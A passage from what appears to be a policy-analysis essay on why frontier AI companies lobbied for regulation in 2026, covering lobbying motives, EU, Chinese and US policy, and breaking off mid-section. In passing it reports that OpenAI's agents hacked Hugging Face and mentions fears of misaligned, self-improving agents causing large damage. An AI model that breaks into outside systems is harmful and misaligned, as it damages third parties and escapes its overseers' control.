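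profit = (α + rγ)² ÷ 9, where γ = 1/F₂ − 2/F₁

Here α is the size of the market, r is the strictness of the rule, and F₁ and F₂ measure how well prepared the first firm and its rival are. The rule adds r/F to each firm's cost per unit. The first firm gains from a stricter rule only if γ is positive, which means the rule must add more than twice as much to its rival's cost per unit as to its own.

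Suppose α is 12, so that each firm earns 16 without a rule. A rule that adds 1 to the first firm's unit cost and 3 to its rival's raises the first firm's profit to about 18.8 and cuts the rival's to 5.4. If the rule instead adds only 1.5 to the rival's unit cost, the first firm's profit falls to 14.7 and it has no reason to lobby for the rule.

Kennard tested the idea on 8,216 listed American companies and a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions. Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill when more of their competitors were in areas that depended on coal. This is only a correlation, but individual cases fit it. The electricity company Xcel Energy first opposed a renewable energy standard in Colorado, then found that the standard hurt competitors with older gas plants more, and in 2007 joined a campaign for a stricter one.

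Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so a law requiring such access would probably cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. But an American statute wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a rule brings less benefit when foreign competitors don't have to follow it.

A second motive is to replace many state laws with one federal law. A developer that sells across the country may prefer one federal law, even a fairly strict one, to separate laws in California, New York, Illinois and any states that follow. In June 2026, a person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were getting ahead of federal preemption and companies were "growing impatient".

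Companies may also support a mild law because they expect a harsher one. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) explains a company's strategy by whether a rule would help or hurt it and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that would lose from a rule opposes it while the pressure is low. Once the rule looks likely, the company hedges by accepting regulation and trying to lower the cost of complying. A company that would gain from the rule supports it if it has a chance of passing and otherwise stays out. Meckling applied this to the European Union's carbon market and thought hedging was becoming more common.

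*Breaking Ranks*, on business and climate policy, argues that a firm may oppose a rule partly because its business allies do. Allies are most united in opposition when most of them would lose from the policy, the policy looks avoidable, and the people around them want them to resist. A company that could accept a rule may therefore stay quiet until others stop opposing it.

Reputation gives companies a reason to care about each other's behaviour. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic and Google also need customers to trust AI. Customers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, and a law that holds all developers to a standard partly solves this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar case in September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where he wrote that strong safeguards are necessary for widespread adoption. Amodei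 rejects the idea that the industry merely has a public relations problem. He called public concern justified in an essay covered by The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Finally, company leaders may believe what they say about the danger, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. A sincere company might want a law because it binds rivals too, but so might a company trying to raise its rivals' costs.

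### Telling the motives apart

Because several motives can lead to the same public statement, a single appeal is weak evidence for any of them. A company's record over several years is more useful:

| Motive | What the company should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Back rules it already meets and weaker rivals don't | It backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
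| One rule instead of many | Back a federal law that overrides the states | It backs a federal law that leaves stricter state laws alone |
| Heading off stricter law | Offer support when a tough bill looks likely, then lose interest if the bill dies | It asks for strict rules when no bill is near |
| Shared reputation | Speak up after any company's accident and prefer visible measures | It backs costly rules that customers will never notice |
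| Sincere concern | Accept expensive limits and lobby for them in private too | It supports a rule in public and resists it in private |

Private lobbying would be the best evidence of the companies' motives, but outsiders rarely see it. The September appeals do count against the simplest version of the first motive, that each company wants to handicap the others. In Kennard's two-firm model, at most one firm can profit from a stricter rule. Four competitors can't all be trying to handicap each other with the same rule, though they could share an interest in handicapping companies outside the group.

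### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience here means how important an issue is to the average voter compared with other issues.

According to *Quiet politics* (2011), when voters don't care about an issue, managers can rely on their strong lobbying capacity and on legislators' and reporters' deference to their expertise. These advantages are unusually large in frontier AI because the companies know things about their models that nobody in government knows. A company that wanted weak rules would therefore do best to keep voters uninterested and settle the details with a few committee staff.

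In 2026, AI company leaders warned the public about disaster, which made the issue more visible and should have reduced their own influence. That is some evidence that they were sincere. But they may have already been unable to keep the issue out of the news, and so tried to shape the coverage instead. By June, the Democratic senator Gary Peters was telling Semafor that "the public has turned against AI".

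But Culpepper's definition is stricter than the ordinary sense of the word. In a September AP-NORC poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, yet AI and data centres came last of five issues on election day. Frontier safety was getting a lot of attention in Washington but still fairly little from voters, so the companies may have lost less influence than the headlines suggested.

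A decade after his book, Culpepper added in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that business had become more divided and that individual companies were replacing trade associations as the main lobbyists. This lets governments play companies off against each other. After the financial crisis, once large British banks saw that harsh reforms were coming, each concentrated on its own problems instead of defending their common interests. AI policy looks similar, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own plans, fund different political groups and disagree about what a law should contain.

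### What two studies found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei, Ezell and two colleagues, reports on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, mostly American. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were important in AI.

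Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in 9. Influence through the media and influence through executives' high status each came up in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4. One interviewee thought apparent industry consensus was the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it.

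When asked what they feared, most interviewees named weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, and two of these doubted that it was happening. One of them said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars, presumably because compliance costs little by comparison. The interviewees also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought some companies put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they pay little and their competitors have to catch up.

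Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts have in mind, but not how much any channel changes a law. Prompting interviewees with a list probably raised some of the counts, and everything they said about motives was second-hand. The interviews also took place before any frontier AI law or AI super PAC existed.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, had a larger sample and asked a narrower question. From February to June 2020 the European Commission invited comments on its plans for what became the AI Act, and received 1,216. The researchers left out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and responses without a clear identity, which left 505. About 40% came from businesses. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about the dangers of AI and six about how important various mandatory requirements were, all on a scale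 from 1 to 5. These are the scores their models predict:

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than everyone else, but still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies supported strict rules about as much as other businesses did (4.06 versus 4.22), and the difference could easily be chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, which suggests that companies with more to lose want looser rules.

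Ticking "important" on a form commits a respondent to nothing, which may partly explain the high scores across the board. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release and covered AI in general, so it can't show what frontier developers want. Still, both studies suggest that companies tend to accept regulation in principle and then work to make it lighter.

### From June to September 2026

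OpenAI's early record fits that description. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied the EU to water down the AI Act. Altman risked little by praising licensing because Congress had no bill that would create it, whereas the EU was well on the way to passing a law. He may also have believed in licensing but disliked the European version, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047.

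On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law. Under what the company called "reverse federalism," Congress would adopt the parts shared by the three state frontier laws as national law. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Altman spent the following day on Capitol Hill promoting the plan to leaders of both parties.

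The plan was more detailed than anything Altman had proposed in 2023, but weaker in one way. A licensing agency can refuse a licence, whereas the Center could only recommend changes. If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The blueprint also called for Congress to override state laws on the same risks. The second and third motives explain these terms better than sincere concern does, although a new agency with few staff might reasonably start with limited powers.

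The tone changed after the Hugging Face hack became public. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and said the world might have to pace AI development. On 28 July, one week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

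The letter's signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). News reports often described the letter as a call for a slowdown, but Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for slowing down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's statement endorsing the letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, similarly places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

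The signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than a company statement. Most employees gain little from preemption or from a rival's compliance costs, and many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too, and the letter did not commit signatories to anything.

On 9 September Lehane said that the policy window was open "for now". He asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, and endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said recent jumps in capability had changed its mind. His post pointed readers to the June blueprint but didn't repeat its explicit call for preemption.

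This was OpenAI's clearest change of position, but it came only after all four bills had passed the legislature and needed just the governor's signature. An endorsement in the spring, when legislators were still bargaining over the text, would have helped the sponsors more and been better evidence of OpenAI's motives.

Amodei's essay followed three days later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face hack showed what a more capable system might do. He thought that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

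1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with China, while keeping advanced chips away from it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that companies should also set standards voluntarily because laws take time. He had already complained about this slowness in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

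Several Democrats wanted more than Amodei's plan offered. Congressman Ro Khanna said it "doesn't go nearly far enough" and asked for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the kill switch bill, asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November, after the midterms and eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days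 before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.

Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for models it sold. The new proposal would also cover training and internal use, and it would give government the veto that OpenAI had left out in June. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

This appeal is the hardest of that year's to explain by self-interest. Anthropic, then newly listed, was asking for a law that could stop it from selling its main product, and Amodei said the company had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic had its investors' money by then, and that waiting periods most benefit whoever is ahead when they begin. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the appeal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

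### Money in the elections

The industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation during these months. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier 2026) reports that eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. By April 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation, had raised more than $125 million from donors including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it discloses its donors and doesn't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic was a major donor to Public First Action, a non-profit on the other side of the debate.

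Brockman's donation complicates OpenAI's September appeal. The money was his own, not the company's, but a legislator deciding how seriously to take Lehane's post would have noticed that OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against candidates who supported regulation.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Attacking him was also a warning to legislators elsewhere, but Illinois legislators still went on to pass SB 315.

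In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Neither side's spending can explain much of this result, because AI ranked so low among voters' concerns. Even a list of winning candidates would be hard to interpret, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing people who were going to win anyway.

Campaign spending can influence politicians without changing an election result. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates opposed to "misguided" technology regulation, many officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that managers get their influence from lobbying and deference, not campaign donations. If he was right, the super PACs suggest that part of the industry no longer trusted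 those methods to work.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In the version economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, regulatory capture happens when established companies support strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as industry influence producing a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, rules that are too weak or missing altogether can also count as capture.

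The companies' replies mostly address Stigler's version. Lehane wrote that a federal law should apply only to the few well-funded frontier companies and spare startups and small developers. He also argued that such a law would reduce the concentration of power, since the frontier companies now largely write their own rules. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to limit the burden on smaller companies. Some critics fear that frontier rules will be used against open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic replied in the summer that it had never advocated banning them.

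These replies are fairly convincing about startups. A company with ten employees will not train a model large enough for the Illinois law to cover, and the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with high revenues. The replies are less convincing about companies just behind the leaders, which would face all the duties as soon as they began to compete. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, because such accusations often come from investors and companies that would themselves prefer no regulation.

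The broader version is the more serious charge against OpenAI's June plan. The public could end up with less protection than the states would eventually have provided if a federal law cancelled state rules, gave the federal tester no power to stop a release and let companies go ahead when the tester was late. Lehane would presumably reply that the three state laws were meant as a foundation and that Congress should go further. Congress has not yet adopted a federal rule. If it passes a law, anyone could test the charge by comparing the final text with each company's published plan to see whose exceptions survived.

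### An opening the models mostly missed

Few of the theories predicted that an industry would start the push for its own regulation. Kingdon thought interest groups mostly block or adjust proposals. Birkland's account begins with an accident and explains the timing of the July letter reasonably well, but it describes industry as trying to contain the damage. Movement theory lists divided elites and influential allies as opportunities for outsiders, but in September the elites used the opportunity themselves.

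Punctuated equilibrium theory explains these openings a little better. When the people with the most expertise stop describing their product as safe, they weaken the shared understanding that supports a policy monopoly. But the theory doesn't explain why they would stop.

Research on business and climate comes closest to explaining the companies' behavior. Meckling's model explains why OpenAI became friendlier to federal rules as the states legislated and its own accident increased the pressure. But the model covers only how companies respond to pressure, and in September company leaders were adding to it. Kennard's model explains why some companies break with their industry, but not why four competitors did so on the same day. Shared reputation and sincere fear are more plausible explanations for that, probably in a mix that varies by company.

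The companies had no common bill that autumn, which helps explain the result. OpenAI had a blueprint. Amodei had three steps that relied heavily on voluntary action, and he didn't outline a statute until eleven weeks later. When companies propose both voluntary standards and a law, a reluctant president can easily accept only the standards, which is roughly what happened in the White House accord of 29 September.

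Support from the companies also helped less in Congress than one might expect. Semafor reported in June that Republican critics of the industry, such as Josh Hawley, were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, and that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit. In September, Khanna and others treated Amodei's plan as the least Congress should do, while Trump thought it went too far. The House was about to leave for the campaign, so there was no time to build a majority for a compromise.

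An earlier company-led opening, in climate policy, got further. A group of companies that included BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar published draft climate legislation. The House modelled a bill directly on that draft and passed it in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

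## Openings created by governments and rivalry between states

The European Commission, which has the sole right to propose EU laws, published a draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. It didn't wait for an accident, a protest or an appeal from company leaders. Other governments have also acted without public pressure. A president can sign an order without a vote in Congress, and security agencies can ask to examine a technology because of what an enemy might do with it. Officials may also act because they fear another country is getting ahead, or they may copy a rule from abroad.

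Fear of another country can also work against regulation. Opponents of American frontier AI rules often argue that China would gain from them. Since 2021, rivalry has weakened some rules and helped produce others.

### The multiple streams model outside Washington

Kingdon based his model on interviews in Washington, and parts of it need changing to fit other political systems. Ackrill, Kay and Zahariadis, in *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy*, reviewed studies that adapted it to the EU. The model's assumptions carry over easily, because EU officials and ministers come and go and often disagree about what kind of problem they are discussing. The politics stream is harder to apply because, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out, nobody knows whether Europe has one public mood or one in each country.

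*Explaining European agenda-setting using the multiple streams framework* (Herweg, 2016) defines an EU equivalent for each part of the framework and tests the adapted version on three natural gas laws, passed in 1998, 2003 and 2009. The framework explained how the first and third laws reached the agenda, but some of the conditions it treats as necessary were missing for the second. This partial failure helps answer critics who complain that the framework can explain anything.

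The first gas law also shows that a law can pass despite broad early opposition. Almost all the member states opposed it and could have blocked it, according to Herweg (2013), in *Explaining the Regulatory Shift in the European Natural Gas Market*. The Commission even depended on the gas monopolies for the technical knowledge it needed to write the law, much as governments now depend on AI companies.

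Autocracies need bigger changes. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, define them as systems without contested elections, which usually censor the media as well. They derive sixteen hypotheses about how subjects reach the agenda in such systems. The main differences are these:

| Part of the model | Contested elections and a free press | Neither |
|---|---|---|
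| Who persuades officials that there is a problem | Journalists, academics, parties, interest groups, civil servants | Mostly people close to the leader and in the bureaucracy |
| What makes a problem urgent | Officials fear losing an election | The leader fears for the regime or for key supporters |
| What a proposal needs most | Feasibility, tolerable cost, specialists' approval, likely votes | The leader's expected approval |
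| What opens a political window | An election or a change in the national mood | A new leader or senior official, or a change of mood among the public or the elite |

Officials in autocracies will report a flood, but they may hide a failure caused by their own policy, and without a free press they can often avoid exposure. Herweg and colleagues therefore expect autocracies to ignore many problems for longer and to react very quickly when one threatens the regime. A leader's favourite project can also go ahead even if it is unaffordable or technically unsound. Interest groups still have some influence. In China, property companies and local governments twice blocked a reform of the rules on urban demolition.

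A serious objection is that when one leader controls the media, picks the experts and makes the decisions, the three streams aren't independent, so saying that someone "joined" them explains little. Herweg and colleagues answer that independence is only a conceptual device, and that scholars have questioned it in democracies too. This justifies keeping the framework's terms, but they still explain little. Applications are plentiful, since *The multiple streams framework beyond democracies* draws on 101 English-language articles about autocracies. But the article that introduces the sixteen hypotheses doesn't test them.

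### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act regulated AI by its use. It would have imposed strict duties on a system that screened job applicants, for example, but none on a spam filter. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks and many others.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that ChatGPT made the gap impossible to ignore, but that some people already knew about it. Uuk writes that the Future of Life Institute and others raised it in a consultation in August 2021. (Uuk works for the institute, which campaigned for rules on models.) Slovenia suggested separate treatment that November, while it was chairing the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. France took up the idea when it chaired the Council in 2022, and by the end of that year the Council had agreed on some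 duties for providers of general-purpose systems.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting inside the Commission, recalls the process less favorably. In an interview relayed by Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post hostile to the Act, he said the Council was a week from finishing its text when ChatGPT appeared. This created "enormous time pressure". Lawmakers added a section on models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate one. The terms of the Commission and Parliament were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to pass something before then.

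Uuk and Mazzini disagree about whether the result was good, but both say that a bill was already moving, an event drew attention to a gap in it, and a deadline was approaching. Washington had no comparable bill when the same event occurred. Brussels and Washington differ in too many ways for this contrast to prove that the bill made the difference, but it is what Kingdon would have expected.

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with graded duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission deadlocked on 10 November, when negotiators walked out. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of the graded duties, according to a joint paper described in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*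 (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on the day of the walkout he would have put the chance of a law at "maybe 0% or 10%".

France pushed for rules on general-purpose models in 2022 but resisted them in 2023, with Emmanuel Macron as president both times. By then France had Mistral, an AI start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. TIME reported that the German AI company Aleph Alpha also opposed the rules. The two companies' opposition fits Kingdon's view of interest groups as blockers better than most of what American AI companies did in 2026.

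The negotiators reached a deal in December anyway. All providers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, and providers of the most capable models would have more. France and Germany continued to resist. Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate more than other countries, and Germany's digital minister called the rules unfair to smaller companies, as Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* describes. Neither government stopped the law, which the EU enacted in 2024, more than a year before California's SB 53.

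The most likely reason is the calendar. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) explains that the negotiators were trying to finish before Parliament dissolved for the 2024 elections. Missing that date would have left the unfinished law to a new Parliament and Commission. The deadline seems to have helped the law's supporters, because all three institutions had already spent years on the text, whereas deadlines in Congress usually help a bill's opponents.

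Providers of the most capable models must now evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order a model off the market. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff by July 2026.

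### The Digital Omnibus

The next opening moved policy in the opposite direction. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included amendments to the AI Act. Those amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The process took a little over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

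Strict duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of another product. It probably passed quickly in part because the duties would otherwise have taken effect within days. The amendment was also much narrower than the Act.

Governments opened this window. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to October 2024, when the heads of the member governments asked for action on two reports about Europe's weak competitiveness by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. A month later they called for a "simplification revolution". Kraus writes that the Trump administration was also lobbying against the AI Act. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues,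 2025) describes the Omnibus as a response to growing geopolitical competition.

Silicon Continent had predicted that no such delay would happen. It argued that the EU has little money to spend, so its officials build careers by writing rules and won't admit that a rule was a mistake. Soon afterwards the Commission proposed the delay. The argument may still explain why the Commission proposes so many laws, but these incentives are evidently not strong enough to stop it from postponing one.

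The Omnibus postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, but the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule, so the Omnibus changed less for frontier AI than news about the delays suggested. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A push for competitiveness can evidently also produce a new ban, if the ban is popular and places little burden on the leading companies.

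### China's rules on generative AI

China moved faster than the EU or the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final rules on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

The rules require services offered to the public to respect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. These requirements apply however powerful the model is, so they mainly regulate content rather than frontier safety. The final text was milder than the draft. The draft would have required output to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for providers to take effective steps towards accuracy. The final version also exempts research that isn't offered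 to the public.

Herweg and colleagues' hypotheses fit this well. A chatbot that generates unscripted answers about politics threatens the government's control of information, which is the kind of problem they expect an autocracy to treat as urgent. Strict control of content also suits the ruling party's ideology. The softer final text is consistent with their suggestion that industry can have some influence, and with the government not wanting its companies to fall behind American ones.

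But routine could explain much of this equally well. The same agency had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on synthetic images and audio, in force from January 2023, so it didn't need a crisis to issue a third set in the same style. Outsiders can't see the discussions that would settle the question, and nobody is allowed to publish the answer, so a model that depends on who persuaded whom is hard to test.

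China's speed probably owed as much to the type of instrument as to autocracy, since these were "interim measures" from regulators and not a statute. American agencies can also move quickly, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, also warns against treating China as a single actor. Local governments there experiment with AI policy, and technology companies act as co-regulators, as they do in the United States. Wu describes a "regulatory arms race" between the two countries, in which each responds to the other.

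### The White House in 2026

The Trump administration began the year trying to prevent regulation. In March it sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the recommendations as a lean document with seven pillars. The administration's position shifted in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release.

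The White House began to consider reviewing models like Mythos before release, even though Mythos had harmed nobody and voters weren't demanding action. Mythos could find thousands of software flaws, which made it a security matter. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process under which companies would release models once they had been "proven safe". According to CSIS, this was the first time the administration had explored such a review.

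The Trump administration retreated within weeks. Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the main change was to how early developers were asked to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models. Earlier drafts had asked for access 90 days before release, and the final order asked for 30. Participation was voluntary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as the industry's "latest victory".

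| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Recommended a national law that would override state laws | No |
| 2 June | Ordered a process for sharing models before release | No |
| 12 June | Barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable | Yes, until the end of the month |
| 29 September | Signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies | No |
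| 4 October | Announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | No |
| 3 December | Published deadlines for the Accord | No |

The only binding measure in the table came ten days after the voluntary order. It restricted who could use the models but didn't require anyone to make them safer.

Security agencies had several roles by then. The Department of War had agreed in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A department that relies on these products has reasons to want them both tested and available soon. Much of the work was also not public. By September the framework for carrying out the June order was still unpublished, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. These conditions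 suit what Culpepper called quiet politics, in which companies' expertise counts for more.

The September Accord relied on the companies to check themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a move in the opposite direction from June, when the government had at least asked to look at the models. The Accord does leave a door open. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a conservative outlet, accepts that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump himself has ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

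Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission and has cited as an example how financial regulators developed risk models with banks. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

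On 3 December the White House and the companies added deadlines to the Accord. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors. However, the auditors may not publish their findings.

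The year's events fit the idea of institutional friction, since the White House acted six times while Congress passed no frontier safety law. Kingdon's model also explains well how the June order began. Mythos was the problem, and testing before release was an existing proposal, already in use under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither idea explains why the order's review period shrank by two-thirds between May and June. Birkland's theory fits worst, because the most serious attempt at government review came before the summer's break-ins, and the response after them was lighter.

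### Summits and copied rules

Governments have also tried to create openings for each other to regulate frontier AI. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 20 companies have signed them, by CSIS's count.

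The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit and focused on investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". India named the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Kraus found that the G7, a group of large democracies, did not use the word "safety" in its 2025 statement on AI.

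Kraus attributes much of this to Trump's return to office, along with competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is useful. Trump's return can't be the whole explanation, because France turned against the rules on general-purpose models in 2023 and began planning the Paris summit before Trump won the election.

Summit declarations are a poor guide to what legislators do, however. While the summits were dropping the word "safety", CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills or laws, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers were expected to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Some of this overlap clearly came from copying. State bills took their high computing threshold from Biden's 2023 order, and the G7's code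 of conduct drew heavily on promises companies had made to the White House.

The milder rules spread best through copying. CSIS concludes that modest bills resembling what companies already did became law, while the strictest failed. The kill switch in SB 1047 does not appear in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. A country that copies the common core will therefore get a rule quickly, but that rule may barely change how the leading companies behave.

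Two more appeals came in November 2026. On the 9th, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it has no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, signed even though their own government did not. On the 23rd, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He can't adopt a framework himself, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, haven't shown that they want one.

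### Does rivalry with China shut openings?

The claim is that officials refuse to regulate because they expect regulation to slow their own country's companies and let a rival catch up. Trump gave almost exactly this reason in May 2026. The European resistance of 2023 followed the same logic, although the rivals Europeans feared most were American.

Several episodes don't fit:

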